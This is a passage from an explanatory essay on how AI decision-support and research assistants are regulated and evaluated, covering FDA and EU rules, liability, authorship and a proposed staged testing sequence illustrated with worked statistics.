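Another team asked the co-scientist to rank cancer genes. Its ranking was clinically sound, but many of its references led to unrelated papers, and it sometimes misapplied the rules for classifying mutations. The team also found it hard to write simple criteria for checking its output. Keenan, who manages the programme, thought the "almost right" results were the most dangerous.

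The researchers still found the software useful. It connected Hui's data to animal studies and tissue atlases in a fraction of the time the team would have needed, and it suggested a new line of research. But the pilot had no comparison group, so the time savings are users' estimates, and METR's study of developers showed that such estimates can be far off.

### AI-designed safety evaluations

Research on AI safety often has no laboratory result to show whether an idea was good. In one such task in METR's November work, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's staff then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

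METR now rates newer AI models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It is still possible that none of their designs are useful, since a competently designed evaluation may not be worth running.

The scores depend on the judgement of METR's staff, so they need a human baseline, as MYCIN's did. Including evaluations designed by people among those designed by AI would show how often the staff approve of a human researcher's proposal.

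The task also tested models working alone, so it did not show whether they would help a researcher. A safety researcher might still benefit from an assistant whose proposals are mostly useless, if one in 20 leads to a good idea and the other 19 take only a few minutes to reject. To find out, a laboratory could randomly assign researchers to design evaluations with or without the assistant, then have people rate the evaluations without knowing which were designed with its help. It should also record how long the researchers spent, instead of asking them afterwards how much time they saved.

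## The law on decision support and who answers for wrong advice

The law did not require METR to test AI assistants on working developers, nor does it require a company to run such a trial before selling an assistant to scientists. Medicine does have a regulator for this purpose, but American companies can sell many kinds of clinical decision support without giving the regulator any evidence that the advice is good, provided the software does not count as a medical device.

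### When advice counts as a device

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the Act. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or monitors.
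2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

Breast-screening software fails the first criterion because it analyses images. Warnings about drug interactions can meet all four, so alerts like those that New York clinicians nearly always overrode generally need no FDA review.

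The fourth criterion is the most important, because it makes the clinician the safeguard. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating who the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also point out anything unusual or missing in the patient's data. In the agency's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the advice.

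None of the four criteria sets a minimum accuracy. A developer could meet the fourth by honestly describing a mediocre validation study. The government can bring a type of software back under regulation if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely, but the software stays exempt until it does.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The 2022 version had treated software as a device if it gave a risk score for a particular disease, or if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. The law firm Covington points out that the rule on single answers seemed to force developers to list alternatives even when only one treatment was appropriate.

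Under the new guidance, software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other three criteria. It treats some risk scores the same way. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that this approach lets the agency enforce the rules later if it sees a need.

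The new boundary is hard to locate. The FDA would tolerate software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but would regulate the same software if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that nobody can tell which periods in between would need review. Covington adds that the guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate", so developers have to judge for themselves what qualifies. The disagreements among MYCIN's evaluators showed how difficult that judgement can be.

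On 7 January the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports. That document, written with regulators from other countries, asked developers to show that the software's output is linked to the medical condition, that the software processes its data correctly, and that the output serves its purpose in the intended patients. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes the January changes as a lean towards deregulation. The practical effect of the withdrawal is unclear, because the decision-support guidance that the FDA reissued three weeks later still links to the international version and lists it among the policies the agency intends to follow.

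Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment first. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) suggests the changes may have been large enough to require it, which could give opponents grounds to sue. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores and suggested diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. The Epic Sepsis Model did much worse in Michigan's independent test than in Epic's own figures, which supports their warning.

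### An antibiotic adviser and a sepsis alarm

Two of the FDA's examples closely resemble programs with a long record. One recommends a specific antibiotic, as MYCIN did, and the other raises an alarm for sepsis. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) go through both in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*.

| Criterion | Antibiotic adviser | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
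| 1. No images or signals | Met: uses symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Met, if it uses only ordinary entries in the record |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Recommendation to a professional | Not met, because it names one drug, but the FDA does not enforce this | Not met, because it gives a specific diagnostic output |
| 4. Independent review | Met, if the doctor can see the basis and has time to check it | Not met, because the decision is urgent |
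| Result | No FDA review | Medical device |

Some small changes would make the antibiotic adviser fail these criteria. If it also analysed spectroscopy data to identify the bacteria, it would fail the first. MYCIN's meningitis advice would probably have failed the fourth, because a doctor can't wait long before treating meningitis.

The FDA's 2022 guidance already treated sepsis alarms as medical devices, but hospitals also used alarms the agency had not reviewed. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model years before April 2024, when the FDA authorised the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. The guidance describes the agency's current thinking and is not binding.

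Another pair of examples differs only in what the software discloses. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved drugs for the patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program gives the doctor the full study reports and the strength of each study, and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it is not a device. The depression program omits the full reports and doesn't identify the best matches, so it is a device, even if its rankings are better.

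### Can clinicians check the advice?

The fourth criterion assumes that clinicians can judge a recommendation if they can see the basis for it. Discouragingly, health workers in Kano followed helpful and harmful suggestions at almost the same rate. However, they had much less training than doctors and lacked some of the background information the FDA recommends. There is no comparable test of doctors who have all of it. In its guidance, the FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases".

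Review also has a cost when the clinician is moderately good at it. Suppose that software gives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and that a doctor rejects half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones:

wrong advice rejected: 50 × 0.5 = 25

right advice rejected: 950 × 0.1 = 95

The doctor has let 25 errors through, caught another 25, and rejected 95 good recommendations. Whether patients are better off depends on how serious the caught errors were and on what the doctor did instead of following the good recommendations.

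The stated basis may also have little to do with how the software reached its advice. Watson for Oncology's recommendations did not come from the journal articles it displayed, so a doctor who read those articles carefully would not have been checking how the software reached its recommendations. A language model's explanation has the same problem, because it is more text from the same model and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

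The FDA is concerned about automation bias, which it expects to be worse when a decision is urgent. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the agency still supports this with a single 2004 article, published by an aerospace institute. That article is weak evidence, but newer experiments, including some with radiologists, support the concern. If anything, they suggest that the FDA's focus on urgent decisions is too narrow, since the bias also appears in mammogram reading, which is rarely urgent.

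### Intended use and planned updates

If software is a device, its developer has to state its intended use, and the FDA judges the evidence against that statement. A company can't market a sepsis alarm for children or for use in ambulances on evidence that it works for adults on hospital wards. A significant change to the intended use normally needs a new application. The limit applies to the seller, but doctors may generally use an authorised device for other purposes at their own risk.

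Device rules were designed for products that stay the same. Since December 2022, US law has let companies ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Without an approved plan, a company has to return to the FDA whenever retraining significantly changes its model. The plan describes the changes, explains how the company will make and test them, and assesses their risks.

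For example, a company might plan to retrain its sepsis model every year on each hospital's own records. The plan could require a test on recent patients whose records had not been used to train it, and allow the update only if it caught at least as many cases without raising more false alarms. An update that passed could go ahead without a new application. The company would still need one for an update that failed, or for a version for children, which would change the intended use.

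Such plans are harder to write for assistants built on another company's language model. The developer may not know when or how the model will change. It can stay on one version, but only while the supplier keeps that version running.

Language models also fit poorly with the idea of a narrow intended use. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) reports on a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article which argued that general-purpose models used in medical practice probably meet the definition of a device yet remain largely unregulated. The article proposed licensing them somewhat like clinicians. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way".

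The FDA took up part of this idea in a discussion paper in August 2026. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the paper would grade software separately on how much it does without supervision and how bad the consequences of an error would be. Developers would first run benchmarks, then confirm the results clinically, for example with stored patient data, prospective studies or "shadow deployment" (a silent trial). The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Katten (2026) notes that companies might have to monitor the underlying language model as well as their own product.

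Lenz criticises the paper for not explaining how a developer should set the standard a generative system must meet. He also doubts that the FDA will accept weaker evidence before approval, because the agency has been reluctant to do so in the past. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules. It drew more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### The European rules

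The European Union has no general exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least a class IIa device, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The antibiotic adviser that needs no FDA review would need outside assessment in Europe.

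The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need this assessment. Developers have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The design must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. This goes further than showing them the basis for a recommendation, although awareness alone may not make them better at spotting errors.

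| EU law | Main date for medical software |
|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Has applied since 26 May 2021; some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 |
| AI Act, duties for AI in medical devices | 2 August 2027 in the Act as passed in 2024; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 August 2028 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

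In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, so that most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly. It argued that developers faced two overlapping sets of rules. The move would reduce paperwork, but AI-specific duties would then depend on what the Commission later added to the device rules.

### Who is liable for an injury

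Approval doesn't settle who pays when advice injures a patient. The patient might sue the clinician, the hospital or the developer, and the claims work differently.

A patient who sues a clinician usually claims negligence, and has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused the injury. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, for instance if it left a faulty alarm running after nurses had complained. Under strict product liability, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. American courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software on its own as a product, and a developer can also argue that the doctor made the final decision.

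Negligence law gives doctors an incentive to follow decision-support software only when it agrees with normal practice, which is when its advice is least useful. Suppose the standard treatment is drug A and the software recommends drug B. If the doctor prescribes B and it harms the patient, the doctor has departed from normal practice and may have to justify that in court. If the doctor prescribes A when B would have saved the patient, a lawsuit is much less likely to succeed. This incentive could change if using such software becomes normal practice, because ignoring it might then count as negligence.

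The independent-review criterion makes the clinician's position harder. Software can avoid FDA review because a clinician is supposed to check its advice, and if the advice is wrong, the developer can cite that same check in its defense.

Doctors' organisations have objected to carrying this burden alone. In 2024 Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association (AMA), complained that under a federal anti-discrimination rule, if an algorithm causes discrimination, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now", as quoted by Law360. The AMA's policy on AI in health care would share responsibility according to who is best placed to know about a risk and prevent it. Developers of autonomous systems would answer for those systems' failures, and an organisation that forced doctors to use a system would answer for harm the doctors could not have prevented.

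In June 2026 the AMA also adopted policies insisting that AI remain under physicians' oversight. A doctor who controls a treatment decision has no control over the software's design, and may never see enough cases to notice a flaw. If a flaw causes harm once in 100,000 uses, a doctor who uses the software 2,000 times a year would encounter that harm about once in 50 years. A developer whose customers use it ten million times a year would have 100 cases a year to learn from, provided that hospitals reported them. This difference is a reply to a criticism that could be made of doctors, that they want to keep control of the decision while passing on the liability.

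Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that hospitals and doctors are telling the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The FDA can impose duties on developers, but courts and legislatures decide who compensates patients.

Hospitals and device makers also disagree about who should monitor software after it is sold. According to Healthcare Dive, hospitals told the FDA that this was the manufacturers' job, while a device makers' lobbying group said that models that don't change by themselves may not need such monitoring. The surge in Epic's sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic is a counterexample, because the patients had changed while the model stayed the same. Hospitals see such changes first, so manufacturers would need their data to do the monitoring.

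Europe's new Product Liability Directive makes claims against developers easier. It classes software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. Developers can also be liable for defects that arise from later updates, or from failing to supply a necessary safety update. The directive replaces one from 1985, which still governs products already on the market. The new directive doesn't cover a doctor's negligence, which remains a matter for national law.

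### Researchers answer for their own papers

No regulator approves an AI assistant for general scientific research. The EU's AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. In the United States, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety or effectiveness, but not AI used to discover drugs. Ethics committees review experiments on people and animals, including any an AI proposed, but they don't assess the AI.

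Compensation is also less likely. The new EU directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A laboratory that spent a year and €200,000 following a false lead from an assistant would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

Responsibility therefore falls mainly on the people who sign the paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, requires every author to contribute substantially, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for the work. An AI can arguably meet the first two requirements. The committee says AI should not be an author because it can't be responsible for the work's accuracy and integrity, and requires authors to disclose how they used AI. *Nature* and *Science* also refuse to list AI as an author.

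Funders' rules on AI have concentrated on applications and peer review. Since September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health has refused to consider applications substantially developed by AI, and has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. It also forbids reviewers to use generative AI to assess applications. The European Commission's guidelines tell researchers that they remain responsible for any AI output they use. These rules protect originality and confidentiality, but none requires evidence that an assistant works.

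It is also unclear how much checking a responsible author has to do. US rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that is intentional, knowing or reckless, and exclude honest error. If a scientist publishes a measurement that an assistant invented, it looks like an honest error if they checked a sample of the data and missed it, but a university might call it reckless if they checked nothing. As assistants become more accurate, checking everything will seem less worthwhile, and it will become harder to distinguish honest error from recklessness.

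In mathematics, the dispute in 2026 has been about credit as well as responsibility. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) describes three positions. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company. Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

Anthropic's practice may describe most accurately who did the work, and naming a human who contributed little would be misleading. But Claude can't be disciplined or sued. OpenAI's approach at least names an organisation that can issue a correction, though readers can't tell from a company's name which person understands the argument. The Leiden position keeps a human accountable only if the people who sign have checked the work. The materials discovery paper that MIT disowned had a human author, but that didn't make its data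 reliable.

The choice matters less for a computer-checked proof, since anyone can rerun the check, than for an experiment or a statistical analysis, where readers have to trust that the authors handled the data properly. If someone finds an error five years later, a person has to be able to explain the work, and the version of the model that did it may no longer be available.

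## What the cases share and what a research assistant should pass first

Authorship rules make scientists responsible for their papers, but they don't cover what an assistant should demonstrate before anyone relies on it. Medicine's record offers some guidance.

| Case | Early evidence | Left untested | In use before a test of its effect? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Blinded ratings of its advice on ten cases | Doctors using it; patients' health | Never used on a ward | The team stopped work in 1978 |
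| Leeds program | Silent trial on 304 patients at one hospital | Other hospitals; the program without its forms | No | Less accurate elsewhere; few hospitals kept it |
| INTERNIST-1 | 19 published cases within its coverage | Other diseases; ordinary patients | No, but its successor QMR was | Developers judged it too unreliable for clinics |
| Kidney alerts | Little | Whether patients did better | Yes | No overall benefit; unexplained extra deaths at two hospitals |
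| Block on a drug pair | Randomised trial with monthly safety checks | How many bleeds it prevented | No | Trial ended early after four patients' treatment suffered |
| Epic Sepsis Model | Epic's own accuracy figures | Accuracy elsewhere; effect on patients | Yes | Michigan found far lower accuracy; Epic replaced the model |
| Watson for Oncology | Agreement with doctors | Whether treatment improved | Yes | Clients left; IBM sold the division |
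| Older breast-screening software | Stored mammograms | Ordinary screening | Yes | More recalls, no clear gain in cancers found |
| Swedish breast-screening AI | Randomised trial of 105,934 women | Deaths; other countries | No | More cancers found with less reading |
| AI Consult | Audit of 100 cases | Effect on notes and patients | Yes, an early version | Better notes; no clear change in treatment failures |

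Where software went into use before anyone had checked whether it helped clinicians make better decisions, its makers mostly had evidence about how the software performed alone or how often it agreed with doctors. Early performance figures also tended to come from the developers' own settings and to be lower elsewhere, as they were for the Leeds program and Epic's first model.

There are exceptions. Penda put AI Consult into use early but audited the results and soon ran its own comparisons. The Swedish trial came before wide use and gave good results. Most of the randomised trials that Han and colleagues reviewed also gave good results, although positive trials are easier to publish. MYCIN did well in a careful test, but its developers never offered it to the doctors who were choosing antibiotics badly.

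The table can't show how often decision support fails, because researchers and journalists pay more attention to failures. It is easier to say how often the evidence is missing. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, and only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial. Some of the others may work well, but buyers have little evidence to judge them by.

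### Where research differs from medicine

Some research results are easy to check, however hard they were to find. A proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof, so a mathematician only has to check that the formal statement means what it should. Finding the factors of a very large number can take computers years, but anyone can confirm the factors by multiplying them together. The person checking doesn't need to know how often the software that found them is right.

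If a check reliably catches wrong answers, then

cost per correct result = cost of one check / share of results that are correct

If an assistant is right 5% of the time, each success takes 20 checks on average. That is 20 minutes of work if a check takes a minute, but ten years of laboratory work if each check is a six-month experiment. Accuracy therefore matters far more for an assistant that proposes experiments than for one that writes formal proofs.

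Research tasks also vary more than clinical ones. Drug-alert software checks the same pair of drugs thousands of times, while a scientist may ask a question only once. Suppose an assistant completes 300 test tasks without an error, 30 of each of ten kinds. By the 3/*n* rule from the MYCIN section, its overall error rate is probably below 1%, but its error rate on any one kind could be as high as 10%.

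A laboratory can't rely on complaints to find out that its assistant is making errors. A doctor's mistake usually harms a patient who may come back and complain, but a mistake in a paper often harms people who never used the assistant, such as researchers who build on the result or patients whose doctors rely on it. They may not trace the harm to the paper, let alone to the software.

Research has one large advantage for testing, though, because a laboratory can put known errors into copies of its own work and count how many of them people find with and without the assistant's help. A hospital can't do the equivalent, which would mean giving patients sepsis to test an alarm.

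### What the published frameworks cover

Medical researchers have written guidelines for several stages of testing. These guidelines mostly list what a study should report and don't set a minimum standard for its results.

*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (SPIRIT-AI) adds 15 items to the standard checklist for trial protocols. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (CONSORT-AI), by Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), adds 14 to the checklist for trial reports. Under both, investigators should state the software's intended use and exact version, how poor or missing data are handled, what skill users need, and how the output contributes to decisions. They should also analyse the software's errors or justify not doing so. A laboratory could adopt almost all of this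 unchanged.

DECIDE-AI covers the stage between testing on stored cases and running a large trial, when a few clinicians first use the software on real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, compare this stage to the early phases of drug testing. The guideline's 27 items came from a consensus of 151 experts in 18 countries. The guideline treats users as study participants because a clinician's experience can change how well the software works. A comparison group is optional, and developers may modify the software during the study if they do so safely and report the changes. That makes sense while they are still fixing problems, but such a study can't show how well the final version works.

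The experts thought users' trust affected performance, but they left it out of the checklist because there was no accepted way to measure it. Vasey and colleagues point out that following the checklist doesn't make a study good.

There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, but Kwong and colleagues suggest some questions to ask. Have the data or the patients changed since development? Which groups does the model help or harm? Does it slow down the clinic, and are patients comfortable with it? They checked their repaired model separately by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postcode. A laboratory could compare a research assistant's results by field, programming language and source of data.

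### How users change with experience

A short trial may miss alert fatigue, automation bias or a loss of skill. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such software dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time. They define four effects, which these invented figures illustrate. After six months, reviewers catch the following numbers of errors in 100 faulty scripts:

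- 60, if they have never had the assistant
- 75, if they are using it for the first time
- 70, if they have used it throughout
- 55, if they used it throughout but have just lost it

The effects are then

immediate effect: 75 − 60 = +15

habituation effect: 70 − 75 = −5

global effect: 70 − 60 = +10

skilling effect: 55 − 60 = −5

The assistant helps here, but it helps less as people get used to it, and they have become worse at working without it. A trial that reported only the overall gain of 10 would not show either problem. The Polish colonoscopy study could not isolate a skilling effect because it had no group of doctors who had never used the AI.

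Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. Some users always have the software, some never have it, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. A trial with five periods has ten such schedules, so it needs at least ten users and preferably many more. For a small group, they suggest a simpler design in which each person has the software for the whole trial or not at all.

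They also warn against randomising each decision separately, as the American kidney-alert trial and METR's first study of developers did. Someone who sees flags on half of their scripts gets only half as many false alarms as they would in full use, so such a trial may underestimate fatigue. The method assumes the software stays the same throughout, which seriously limits its use for assistants built on language models.

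### A proposed sequence

The proposed sequence below combines the published frameworks with lessons from the medical cases, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Stage | What it must show |
|---|---|
| 1. Written scope | Users can tell which tasks, data and people the assistant is for, and it refuses or warns about the rest |
| 2. Sealed test with a human baseline | On tasks its developers have never seen, it matches specialists or catches things they miss |
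| 3. Silent trial | It does about as well on the laboratory's live work |
| 4. Supervised use | Users can tell its good advice from its bad advice, and reviewers find no serious harm |
| 5. Randomised comparison | People do better work with it than without it, on a measure chosen in advance |
| 6. Monitored release | It keeps working, and a named owner will switch it off under a rule written beforehand |

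MYCIN's developers proposed nine steps that also began with stated goals and ended with plans for maintenance. The main additions here are the silent trial, the randomised comparison and the stop rule.

For example, an assistant might flag serious errors in statistical code, meaning errors that would change a paper's main conclusion. Its scope might be regression analyses in R and Python written by staff and doctoral students. It would not cover whether the study was well designed. Testers should include scripts outside the scope to see whether the assistant recognises them, much as McCarthy tested MYCIN with a case outside its scope.

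Suppose that 5% of scripts have a serious error, and that the assistant has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. For 1,000 scripts:

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 30% of the flags are correct (40 / 135). If each takes 20 minutes to check, reviewers spend 45 hours finding up to 40 serious errors, or a little over an hour for each. Most laboratories would probably accept that.

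**The sealed test.** A random sample would contain few faulty scripts, so testers need to add more. They need about 250 faulty scripts to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points. If half of the test scripts are faulty, however, 89% of the flags will be correct. A developer who advertised that figure would mislead a laboratory where faulty scripts are rarer and only 30% of flags can be expected to be correct.

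The test also has to stay sealed. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a prompt on 100 faulty scripts, and each version has a true sensitivity of 80%. If their results vary independently, the best version will score about 87% by luck. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a sealed test set stops being independent once its results guide revisions.

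The cases also give reasons not to let another language model do all the grading. Across eight designs, AI judges were little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. In an audit of software that writes clinical notes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%. In the code test, statisticians should decide which scripts are faulty, and other statisticians should review the same scripts without the assistant to provide the human baseline.

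In the silent trial, the assistant runs on new scripts while its flags stay hidden from the analysts. An independent statistician can see the flags once an analyst has finished, in time to stop a faulty paper. The statistician also has to read some unflagged scripts, but reading 300 of them would turn up only three or four errors on average, too few to estimate how many the assistant misses. Adding copies of scripts with known errors would help. If the assistant flags far more or less than the expected 13.5% of live scripts, the team should look for a cause, such as the kind of file format change that made the kidney model fail.

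In **supervised use**, a few analysts see the flags while a second reviewer checks what they do with each one. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that a user may reject a suggestion but still learn from it, so the reviewer should also record partial use.

Suppose reviewers without the assistant read every script and catch 60% of the serious errors, or 30 of 50. With the assistant, they save time by reading only the flagged scripts, so they can catch at most the 40 errors it flags. If they recognise 90% of the correct flags, they catch 36 errors, six more than before. If they recognise only 70%, they catch 28, two fewer than before. They break even at 75% (30 / 40), and testing the assistant alone can't show whether they are above or below that.

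**The randomised comparison.** A trial that counted the errors left in finished scripts would need about 7,300 scripts per group to detect a fall from 20 to 14 errors per 1,000 scripts, according to the formula used for the Kenyan trial. If the errors were planted, the same improvement would be a rise in detection from 60% to 72%, and the formula gives about 240 faulty scripts per group. Forty-eight analysts could review ten faulty scripts each, mixed with sound ones, in a week or two. The trial would need somewhat more analysts than that, because results from the same analyst tend to be similar. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, and analysts who expect them may look harder than usual. The trial would still be far more practical than waiting years for corrections to published papers.

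**Monitored release.** One named person should be responsible for the assistant and have the authority to switch it off. For example, that person might test it every month on 50 new scripts with known errors and withdraw it if it catches fewer than 34. An assistant that still had 80% sensitivity would fail this test by chance about one month in 70.

Checks need to continue for a long time. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study that followed four medical models for two and a half years and found that the decline was most noticeable at one year. There is less guidance on how to run the checks. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, researchers often call for clear ownership and rules for retiring models, but there is little evidence of how organisations handle either in practice.

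The stop rule should not depend on the share of flags that are correct. If analysts learn from the assistant and the proportion of faulty scripts drops from 5% to 2%, 1,000 scripts will produce 16 correct flags and 98 false ones. The share of correct flags then falls from 30% to 14% because the assistant has helped. Conversely, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that a model can keep its accuracy but stop helping, for instance because clinicians no longer act on its alerts. The owner therefore has to check both the assistant's scores and what people do with its flags.

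### Models change faster than trials finish

The main objection to such a sequence is that it takes too long. Fosset and colleagues argue that a conventional trial typically takes a year or more, and that the model it tests may be outdated by the time it ends. They were writing about risk-prediction software, and the problem is worse for language models. The length of task that the best models can complete grows about tenfold in a year at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

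Delaying release can also let errors through. In the example, a university that writes 1,000 scripts a year would catch six more serious errors annually if its reviewers were good at recognising correct flags, so waiting six months would mean missing three of them. If the reviewers were bad at it, the university would catch two fewer errors a year, or one fewer in those six months. But if nobody measures the effect after an immediate release, that harm could continue for years, reaching ten missed errors after five. Testing later is also harder, as METR discovered when developers refused to work without AI.

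**Retesting by version.** A laboratory doesn't have to repeat every stage for every update. For TrialGPT 2.0, software that matches patients to clinical trials, *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) treats any substantive change to the language model, the prompts or the retrieval method as a new version that needs local retesting before clinical use. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new version directly with the old one on sealed cases, with graders who don't know which is which. The FDA's change control plans apply a similar idea to medical devices.

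A laboratory with 1,000 sealed faulty scripts could test four versions on 250 scripts each before needing new ones. If the new version does at least as well and behaves similarly, a short silent trial may be enough. If it raises many more flags or starts rewriting the code itself, the laboratory should go back to supervised use. The earlier randomised comparison still provides evidence about how people respond to flags, but users may check a better model less carefully, so that evidence also becomes outdated.

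Another way to test software that keeps changing is to keep the trial running as it changes. *Adaptive platform trials* (Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira, 2026) explains how one trial can test many interventions within a shared organisation, where separate trials would duplicate work and compete for patients. Researchers can add a new treatment or drop an old one without starting again. A research institute could test new versions of an assistant in the same way, as long as it compared each version with people working without AI at the same time. Using last year's comparison group would confuse the assistant's effect with everything else that had changed.

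Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, go further and would let a system keep learning from its users during the trial, under constant monitoring. This suits assistants that change every week, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing service rather than of any single version. They would also allow such deployments without a comparison group, but researchers could then see only whether performance changed, not whether people would have done as well without the system. They accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots and for systems that work without human oversight.

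**Testing in proportion to the risk.** Abou Mrad and colleagues would base the amount of evidence required on the likely harm, the number of people affected, the amount of human oversight and how quickly someone can reverse a change. For research, how easily someone can check the output also matters. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* accepts that full randomised trials may not always be feasible and suggests silent trials and repeated tests on stored tasks instead. The table below is also a proposal. It applies these ideas to four uses.

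| Use | How people can check the output | Reasonable minimum before general use |
|---|---|---|
| Writing formal proofs | A proof checker, plus a person who reads the statement | Written scope |
| Finding papers | Opening each paper; missed papers are harder to notice | Sealed test, then monitored release |
| Flagging errors in code | A specialist, in minutes | All six stages, with planted errors in the trial |
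| Ranking hypotheses | Experiments that may take years | All six stages, plus experiments on some low-ranked hypotheses |

Unless a laboratory tests some low-ranked hypotheses, nobody will learn that the assistant has rejected a good one. The laboratory could pick one in every ten of its experiments at random from the bottom half of the list. That is expensive, and some laboratories will decide the ranking isn't worth the cost of testing it. They could still use the assistant to suggest ideas, as long as its ranking doesn't decide which ones a scientist sees.

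The objection from speed is therefore a strong reason not to require a year-long trial of a tool whose output anyone can check, but a weak reason to skip a sealed test that takes a few days. Scaling the tests to the risk also creates a loophole, because a company selling an assistant benefits from describing its output as easy to check. Someone outside the company should judge how easy the output is to check, preferably a specialist who has tried to check it and timed how long it took.
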